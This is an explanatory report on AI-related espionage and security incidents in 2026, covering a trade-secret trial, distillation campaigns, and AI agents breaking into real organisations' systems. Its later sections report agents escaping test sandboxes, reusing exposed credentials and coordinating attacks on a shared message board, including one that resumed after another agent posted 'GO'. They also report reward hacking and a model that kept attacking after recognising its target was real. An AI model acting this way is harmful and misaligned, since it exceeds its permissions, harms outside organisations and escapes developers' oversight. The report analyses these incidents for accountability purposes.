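Ding took files describing the hardware and software Google uses to train AI models, but not a model itself. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single computer. Such documents could save a company a lot of trial and error, because large numbers of chips are of little use for training until they can share work efficiently. But the company would still need engineers, training data, and the chips, which the United States restricts. Ding's lawyers told the jury that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use any of the documents. One of them said he "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

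In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. They also argued that he intended to benefit two organizations controlled by the Chinese government.

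On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give officials any trade secrets. Ding had finished uploading the files by late 2023, and the evidence suggested only that by then he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling.

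The theft convictions stood. Each count carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

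The government also used sanctions, which did not depend on the espionage counts. On October 19, three days after Clayton's CNBC interview, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a startup program that had given it seed money; and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a Treasury notice, identifies the law behind the sanctions. The State Department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, a ground that did not require it to show that the Chinese government was involved. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI came from its own research and investment, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

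Sanctions can reach investors in Shanghai whom a San Francisco court cannot, but they do not recover the documents. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected and reported the copying, though by then the material had left the company. An employer can reduce the risk by giving engineers only the files their work requires, watching for bulk copying to personal accounts and asking about outside jobs. These measures make research slower and less pleasant, since engineers often learn from projects that are not their own.

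Foreign governments sometimes direct insiders at American technology companies. A former Twitter employee, for example, was convicted of acting for Saudi Arabia, though he supplied information about users rather than technology. Among cases involving AI technology, prosecutors came closest to proving a link to a state in Ding's, but at present they have lost on that point.

### Copying the weights

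A thief who obtained a frontier model's weights would have something closer to a finished product. With enough suitable chips, an intelligence service could use the model to, for example, look for flaws in foreign software. But the weights would not show how the lab produced them, so the thief would still have to work out how to build the next version. This limits the value of the theft because models become outdated within months.

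The public accusations of 2026 do not include a confirmed theft of model weights. Prosecutors accused Ding of taking documents, and the US agencies' complaints about Chinese developers concern the answers their models gave. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company built and stored its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

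This lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a lab may not notice a theft that leaves the original files in place, and an intelligence agency that learned of it might keep quiet to protect its source. Still, on the public evidence, state theft of frontier weights is a serious possibility but has not been established.

AI models are hard to protect from theft because attackers have so many ways in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes 38 of them, including exploiting software flaws, bribing staff and tampering with hardware. The researchers proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last, and thought that protecting against the most capable states would take much more investment.

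The basic precautions are to keep few copies of the weights, let few people reach them and require a second person's approval for access. A lab can also limit how fast data leaves its network. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a strict limit could slow copying enough to give security staff time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted two-person approval and early limits on outgoing data. But it did not claim that the security standard it was applying at the time would stop a state program aimed specifically at the company.

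### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A rival can gain some of a strong model's abilities through distillation, without breaking into its developer's systems. The rival sends the model a large number of tasks, such as math or programming problems, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

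Distillation is an ordinary technique. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash series, and that academics commonly use distillation in research. American labs object when a competitor distills their models in breach of their terms of use, often through accounts that hide who is using them.

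Complaints about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in 2025, go back to 2024. That year, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly connected with the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they had been targeted. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reported. OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Yusuf Mahmood's April testimony to the committee.

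By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. A busy programmer could easily have that many, which helps explain why a lab may see the pattern only when it compares thousands of accounts.

The White House took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns in a memo reported by WYSU (2026). The most detailed accusation followed on September 8 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and infrastructure. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that they had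 extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

The allegations differ from company to company:

- **DeepSeek** ran organized campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models and used the results to train its R1 and V3 models.
- **Moonshot AI** drew on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its Kimi series, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.
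- **Alibaba** distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- **MiniMax** collected reasoning and training data, and also tried to manipulate Anthropic's programming agent with hidden instructions.
- **StepFun** took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026.
- **Z.AI** had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

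#### How much does distillation help?

Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The three agencies called distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They also disputed DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

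The practice plausibly saved these companies much time and money, since good training examples are expensive and a frontier model can produce them quickly. But the number of exchanges does not show how much of a model's ability came from them. Measuring that would require researchers to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. A distiller also needs a capable model to start from, as well as its own chips and engineers. It learns only from the stronger model's answers and does not get the whole model, as someone who stole the weights would.

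Some of the outrage is also hard to reconcile with the American labs' own position. CyberScoop points out that they face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organizations over material used to train their models. The labs can fairly reply that their case is different because the Chinese companies broke a contract and used false accounts. But the models' answers are harder to describe as stolen secrets, because the labs sell them to any paying customer.

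#### Did Beijing direct it?

The three agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies did not claim to be certain that the government knew, and it could have known about the practice without ordering it. CyberScoop's account of the advisory describes a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. The evidence therefore points to commercial espionage that suits the Chinese state, and Clayton was right to mention commercial spying separately on CNBC.

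#### What the labs can do

A lab can close suspicious accounts, but the agencies described operators whose requests switched automatically to another route when one stopped working. The agencies recommended that companies improve detection and share more information with each other, so that a network of accounts caught by one lab does not move to another.

They also suggested that labs subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil a competitor's training data, and the competitor might not find out until much later. The Next Web points out that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous for a hospital or an engineering firm. Closing an account is cruder, but an innocent customer can at least complain.

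### What the June 2026 memorandum asks of agencies

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a National Security Presidential Memorandum that covers model theft and distillation. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, he directed officials including the defense secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with companies on security measures to prevent others from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models. Agencies must also help industry secure the data centers that run these models.

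Trump also told agencies including the FBI, the DNI's office and the national cyber director's office to build closer relationships with AI companies. The main purpose was to get new models to national security staff sooner, but such relationships could also help counter espionage. An agency that learns of a planned break-in needs to know whom to call at the lab, and the lab needs staff with security clearances to hear the details.

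The memorandum is addressed to officials, so a lab can still choose to spend its money on training rather than security. The executive order on AI security that Trump had signed shortly before also relied heavily on voluntary cooperation. The memorandum's two aims can also conflict. If agencies run frontier models on their own networks, spies could steal the models from more places, and the government has a mixed record of protecting its networks.

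### Spying by AI: Anthropic's 2025 account

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the best-known case of AI doing the spying. Anthropic said it had noticed the operation in mid-September and had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but succeeded in only a few cases.

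People chose the targets and set up a system that split each attack into small tasks. They told Claude it was working for a security company on defensive tests, and many of the tasks would have looked harmless on their own. Claude then studied the targets' networks, searched for weaknesses, gathered login details and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

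That percentage measures labor, so the success rate could still have been low. Anthropic also said that Claude exaggerated its results. Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

Outside researchers had doubts about the report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders use to check whether the same group has entered their networks. Others compared Claude to hacking tools that had automated parts of an attack for years.

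Tentler's objection is less convincing now. *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the FBI warned in November 2026 that Artex, an AI hacking tool anyone can obtain, can break into a network in under three hours. Beaumont's complaint still has force. Anthropic's account is the clearest public claim that a state used an AI agent to do most of the work of a spying campaign. The company could see what the operators asked Claude to do, which is unusually good evidence of their methods, but the case for the state's involvement rests largely on Anthropic's own analysis, which outsiders have to trust.

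### The four countries Clayton named

Most of the detailed evidence concerns China. The evidence on the other countries Clayton listed shows spies using AI as an assistant rather than as a nearly independent hacker.

Google's threat intelligence group gave several examples in a February 2026 report on misuse of its Gemini models. A Chinese group had Gemini analyze vulnerabilities and plan tests against particular American targets. A North Korean group collected information on defense and cybersecurity companies, including technical job roles and salaries, which would help somebody pose convincingly as a recruiter. An Iranian group looked up official email addresses and used Gemini to invent believable reasons for writing to people. Google said it had not seen such groups gain abilities that changed the overall threat. It published that judgment months before Artex became public, so the judgment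 may no longer hold.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used a language model to generate commands to run on a victim's machine. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russian military intelligence.

Clayton's list therefore works well as a list of countries able to use AI for espionage, but much less well as a list of countries known to have taken American AI technology. The detailed public accusations of taking it are mostly against Chinese companies and people.

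### A breach at Clayton's own office

On November 24, 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system used by the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyzes satellite images. Analysts use the system to look for intelligence in public and commercial material. According to the version republished by The Straits Times, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), classified information was not at risk, and one person familiar with the matter said the agencies had resolved the problem. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) and *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) separately confirmed the breach.

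Unclassified data can still be useful to spies. Intelligence agencies buy data that can reveal a lot about individuals, especially when combined with other data. A foreign service that could see what analysts had searched for might also guess which people or places interested them. It was unclear what the hackers had obtained.

Some of the people who spoke to the Times believed the hackers had used Artex. A Chinese engineer released the tool in July 2026 to help organizations test their defenses, and criminals soon adapted it. Security researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses worldwide. Two people said early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China might be responsible, but investigators did not know who had done it.

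The use of Artex is poor evidence on that point. Because the tool is public, a Russian spy or someone with no government ties could have used it, and a state that wanted to hide its role might prefer a tool that thousands of others use. The other early signs may be stronger evidence, but officials have not described them.

Clayton's public tone was calmer in November than in October. On November 22, two days before news of this breach, an interviewer asked him about a reported hack of an FBI crime database. He replied that "cyberprobing, cyberincidents, they have been part of the American economy" for a long time, and that the FBI was dealing with the matter "in the ordinary course". He was probably trying to stop a panic, since Americans had also just lived through several large technology outages that officials did not blame on attackers. Both messages can be correct, but describing the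 hack of a national police database as routine weakens his case that companies should spend more on security.

### Acting national cyber director

By then Clayton had also been put in charge of the national cyber director's office, which coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. On November 19 Trump announced that he was replacing the director, Sean Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Clayton is to run the office until the Senate confirms Davies, who will serve there as a senior adviser in the meantime, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

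The appointment makes it easier for Clayton to act on the espionage warning. He now leads two of the offices that Trump told in June to build relationships with AI companies, the DNI's and the cyber director's, and also chairs the Force. If intelligence analysts learn that a foreign service is interested in a particular lab, Clayton can take the problem directly to the people who coordinate the country's defenses. But the cyber director's office, like the Force, mostly works by persuading other agencies.

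The drawbacks are also fairly clear. Being DNI is a full-time job, and Clayton now has two more while the Force's deadline approaches. He is responsible for both government-wide cybersecurity policy and an agency that hackers have just breached, which makes it harder for him to judge impartially what went wrong. The timing is also poor. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a leadership vacuum just as AI-powered threats were growing.

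Cairncross explained the urgency in September, saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time" to secure their systems and that AI had mostly exposed weaknesses organizations had neglected for decades, according to CyberScoop's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. On that view, much of the work of the office Clayton inherited is routine maintenance, such as replacing outdated software, in which a spy chief has no special advantage.

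### Cryptographic weaknesses as secrets

By December 2026 the labs also had to protect their models' discoveries of weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their statement did not announce a pause.

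Such a finding may be a better target for a spy than a model. An intelligence service that could break a widely used system might read messages it had intercepted years ago, without giving the victims any reason to suspect it. The finding may also be easier to steal. Limits on outgoing data may slow the theft of a huge file of weights, but a mathematical idea could fit on a few pages. An expert who overheard the main step might be able to reconstruct the rest, so a recorder behind a conference room television could be enough to steal it.

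Even a rumor of a weakness has some value, because a mathematician who knows that one exists can search for it with more confidence. This makes it hard for the companies to decide how much to tell the organizations that need to replace vulnerable systems.

In a December 2026 essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A foreign lab with a strong enough model could find the same weakness by itself, with no theft for Clayton's agencies to detect. A pause would then mainly delay the people trying to design replacements.

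The argument is persuasive about research in general, because defenders cannot fix a weakness they do not know about. It is less convincing about a particular finding when no replacement is ready for the vulnerable system. Keeping that finding secret for a few months could give banks and governments time to change their systems, if they use the time and the labs can keep spies out that long.

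## The AI agent hacks disclosed in 2026

Clayton's warning about accountability followed a summer in which AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations. AI labs were training or testing most of these agents at the time. The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated it and published their findings.

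### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. In each task, an agent attacks a program to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold with more safeguards.

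According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped onto the internet on July 8. They guessed that Hugging Face might host answers to the test, and on July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 machines in Hugging Face's live service, collected passwords and keys for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

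According to Dubach (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently because these were related to the test, and that no altered software had reached users. The agents could have done more damage. They edited one private code repository, but the change never went into a release, and they copied some private test data to a public page.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, The Record reported, so the company turned to open models. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, agents attacking OpenAI's own research network set off an alarm at the company.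 Its staff connected the two investigations on July 20 and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts the ten days from the attack on July 11. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company told Hugging Face as soon as it connected its agents to the attack, and most of the delay came from failing to notice what the agents were doing. That is still concerning, because OpenAI could not warn anyone about the attack until it noticed it.

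OpenAI (2026) later added to its first announcement that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that an agent had accessed systems at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The agent had taken over a Modal customer's application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

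### The warnings before July

The first announcement described a "highly isolated environment" and mentioned no earlier trouble. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report gave a much less flattering history. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the earlier warning signs in its headline.

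In May, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at the company had intended. By late May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both the message board and the internet access. On June 26 agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

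The server failed on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. Investigators then found the takeover, shut the server down, and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The company wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 alert had not understood the message board's significance. It also acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

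These warnings matter for responsibility because they made another escape foreseeable. Hugging Face was a less obvious target, but the logs showed that an agent had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file on May 13, and that others had used exposed credentials to create a repository on the site on May 26. OpenAI found no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July attack.

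After the attack, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, locked away the research model's weights, and ended all training and use of that model by July 25. It also delayed some training of its most advanced models. The company has since promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, independently reviewed the agents' behavior.

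### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by July 24. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them had led to break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April.

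In every case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional organization's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

The most serious break-in involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

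Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

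In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic noted that its newest model had behaved best, but cautioned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on outside firms. It later paused some AI training and reorganized staff, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

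Calling these cases agent hacks stretches the term a little, because people had told Claude to break into something. But they had not told it to attack these three organizations, and believed it could not reach them.

### RubyGems

The RubyGems attack happened in May but became known as an AI incident only in September. RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share code written in Ruby. On May 11 and 12, new accounts flooded it with more than 2,000 packages, some of them malicious. Its maintainers noticed at once, closed new registrations for four days, and removed more than 500 packages. SecurityWeek reported at the time that existing packages were unharmed.

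The attack puzzled security companies because the packages were collecting information from British local government websites that anyone could read. On September 11, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) argued in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that a group of OpenAI's internal agents had been looking up facts on the web and had misused RubyGems and a related documentation site to fetch the pages. The agents had also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys, though the researchers could not tell whether the theft had succeeded.

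Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have chosen such names. In a blog post, Willison (2026) found the resemblance to an earlier case, in which agents had misused little-used wikis, more convincing. OpenAI had confirmed that the agents in that case were its own, and those agents had used similar tricks to retrieve similar files. The researchers relied on the published packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds.

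OpenAI said it was investigating the report, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). It also said that the agents' tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). That may well be true, but it would make the case more worrying, because it would mean that agents tried to steal keys while doing an ordinary research task.

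OpenAI had not contacted RubyGems about the attack before September, according to the researchers. Willison saw two possible reasons: OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records, or it had found the attack and kept quiet. The first would suggest poor oversight, while the second would mean OpenAI had chosen not to inform a victim.

### Australia and India

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task entered an Australian government website, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The site was the Medicare Statistics Portal, which covers the country's public health insurance program. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. A statistics site would normally hold totals rather than patients' records, but "non-public" could cover many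 kinds of file.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and criticized OpenAI's response. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) quotes him as saying the agent had "infiltrated" the site. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that the breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

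India disclosed its cases on October 15, the day before Clayton gave his espionage warning on CNBC. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, said several AI developers had voluntarily reported that their agents had exceeded their authorized tasks during research and evaluation runs on the open internet and entered live systems at Indian organizations. The agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. Kanchwala's *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* reports that exposed credentials and overly broad access settings made this possible.

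CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the organizations "could not detect the unauthorised access on their own". The agency also found people using free AI tools to probe Indian systems for money, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). People had decided to carry out those attacks, so they were ordinary attacks made with new tools.

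The publicly named cases are probably a small share of the total. By October 2, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents and was still reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The company said it had introduced new safeguards over several months and still considered Hugging Face the most severe case. It acknowledged that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

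### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for responsibility. The foreseeability entries are judgments based on what each developer knew or could easily have checked at the time.

| Case | Testing or customer use | Human instruction | Foreseeability | Harm | Speed of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's internal test | Attack software in a sandbox | High: agents had already reached the internet and taken over a server | Stolen credentials and private code; access to five customer datasets | Public 10 days after the main attack began, one day after OpenAI made the connection |
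| Anthropic's three cases, from April | Tests run with an outside firm | Break into a fictional organization | Moderate: a check would have revealed the open connection | Stolen credentials, exposed live data, malicious code on 15 systems | Public six days after discovery, about three months after the earliest case |
| RubyGems, May | Probably internal training or testing | Apparently, look up public information | Lower: OpenAI staff first saw warning signs later that month | Four days without new sign-ups; attempted theft of keys | Four months, by outside researchers |
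| Australian portal, June | Unclear | Carry out health research | Moderate: staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May | Access to non-public files | About three months, by the government |
| Indian organizations, dates unclear | Research and evaluation | Tasks that did not authorize the access | Unclear without dates or names | Personal and confidential records read | Announced October 15; delay unclear |

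Hacking was part of the assigned task in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, but apparently not in the RubyGems and Australian cases. A lab that applies its strictest controls only to hacking tests could therefore miss some break-ins.

Victims also do not always notice these intrusions. Hugging Face and RubyGems did, but the Indian organizations and the two companies Anthropic first reached did not. Many victims may never learn that an agent was in their systems unless developers search their own records and report what they find, so any duty to report is very important.

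The cases are also an imperfect fit for Clayton's warning about "products". The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, and OpenAI chose its task, safeguards and network connections. The company would therefore find it harder to blame a customer than if the agent had been on the market.

### PocketOS and customer use

In April 2026, by contrast, an agent working for the software company PocketOS destroyed company data, using access credentials it had found. Because PocketOS was using the agent itself, its choices about what the agent could access matter, as do the choices of the businesses that supplied the model and the tools.

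The harm also differed, because the agents in the hacks mostly read and copied data, while the agent at PocketOS deleted it. A company may be able to replace a stolen password in minutes, but it can recover deleted data only if a usable backup survives.

Agents at Hugging Face and in India also used credentials that somebody had left where an agent could find them. Finding a password does not give an agent permission to use it. Leaving credentials exposed is a mistake, but it does not excuse the developer of an agent that uses them.

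Customers' use of AI agents can also harm outsiders on a much smaller scale. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another gym customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Its user had wanted a place in a class but had not explicitly approved either step.

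### Why agents enter systems without being told to

An AI agent may break into a system without intending harm, because the break-in looks like a step toward finishing its task and nothing in its training or environment stops it.

Training can encourage this. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to favor the methods that scored well. If the scoring system rewards a shortcut, the model learns to take it, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and earned a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

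Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. They might have had less reason to continue if they'd had an acceptable way to report that a task could not be done.

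Most agents on the message board had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the extra break-ins did not raise their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some questioned whether the attack was allowed. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and "risky", but added "Yet goal solution". The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had begun treating each other's messages as instructions. One paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then resumed after a different agent posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

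Another cause in Anthropic's cases was that Claude usually believed the systems it reached were part of the exercise, because its instructions said it was offline. But this belief does not fully explain what Opus 4.7 did, since it continued after recognizing that its target was real.

### The dispute over "rogue"

News reports often described the agents as rogue. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a DW article, attributed the word to OpenAI, although the company's July announcement did not use it. Fox also used "rogue" in its page title for Clayton's separate interview with Lara Trump.

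Some of the evidence supports the label. OpenAI wrote that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and started gaining access and collecting credentials that might help the group. Few people would have predicted this in a test where each agent was supposed to work alone. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) as of security.

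Critics of the label think it draws attention away from the developer. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended, not one that turned against them. The security company Gridinsoft's blog post *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* argues that the useful question is whether containment and monitoring were strong enough for the abilities under test. People decided how much access the agents had, who monitored them, and when to stop.

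Anthropic similarly argued that the incidents involving its own models were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) gave the impression of an escape, but Anthropic said Claude had used a connection that was already open. There is good evidence for Anthropic's view of the incidents, but that view also serves its interests as the seller of the models, and it fits Opus 4.7 less well than the other two models.

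OpenAI's later experiments support the critics. The agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get, so the setup is a large part of the explanation.

Both sides are partly right, because a company can foresee the general danger from an agent without being able to predict exactly what it will do. When OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, it had no particular reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face, but its staff had just shut down a server that OpenAI's agents had taken over.

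## Whether criminal hacking law covers an AI agent's developer

Clayton's phrase "cop on the beat" could mean, at its strongest, that the government will prosecute companies for hacks by their AI agents. Prosecutors would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which Congress passed in 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 1030).

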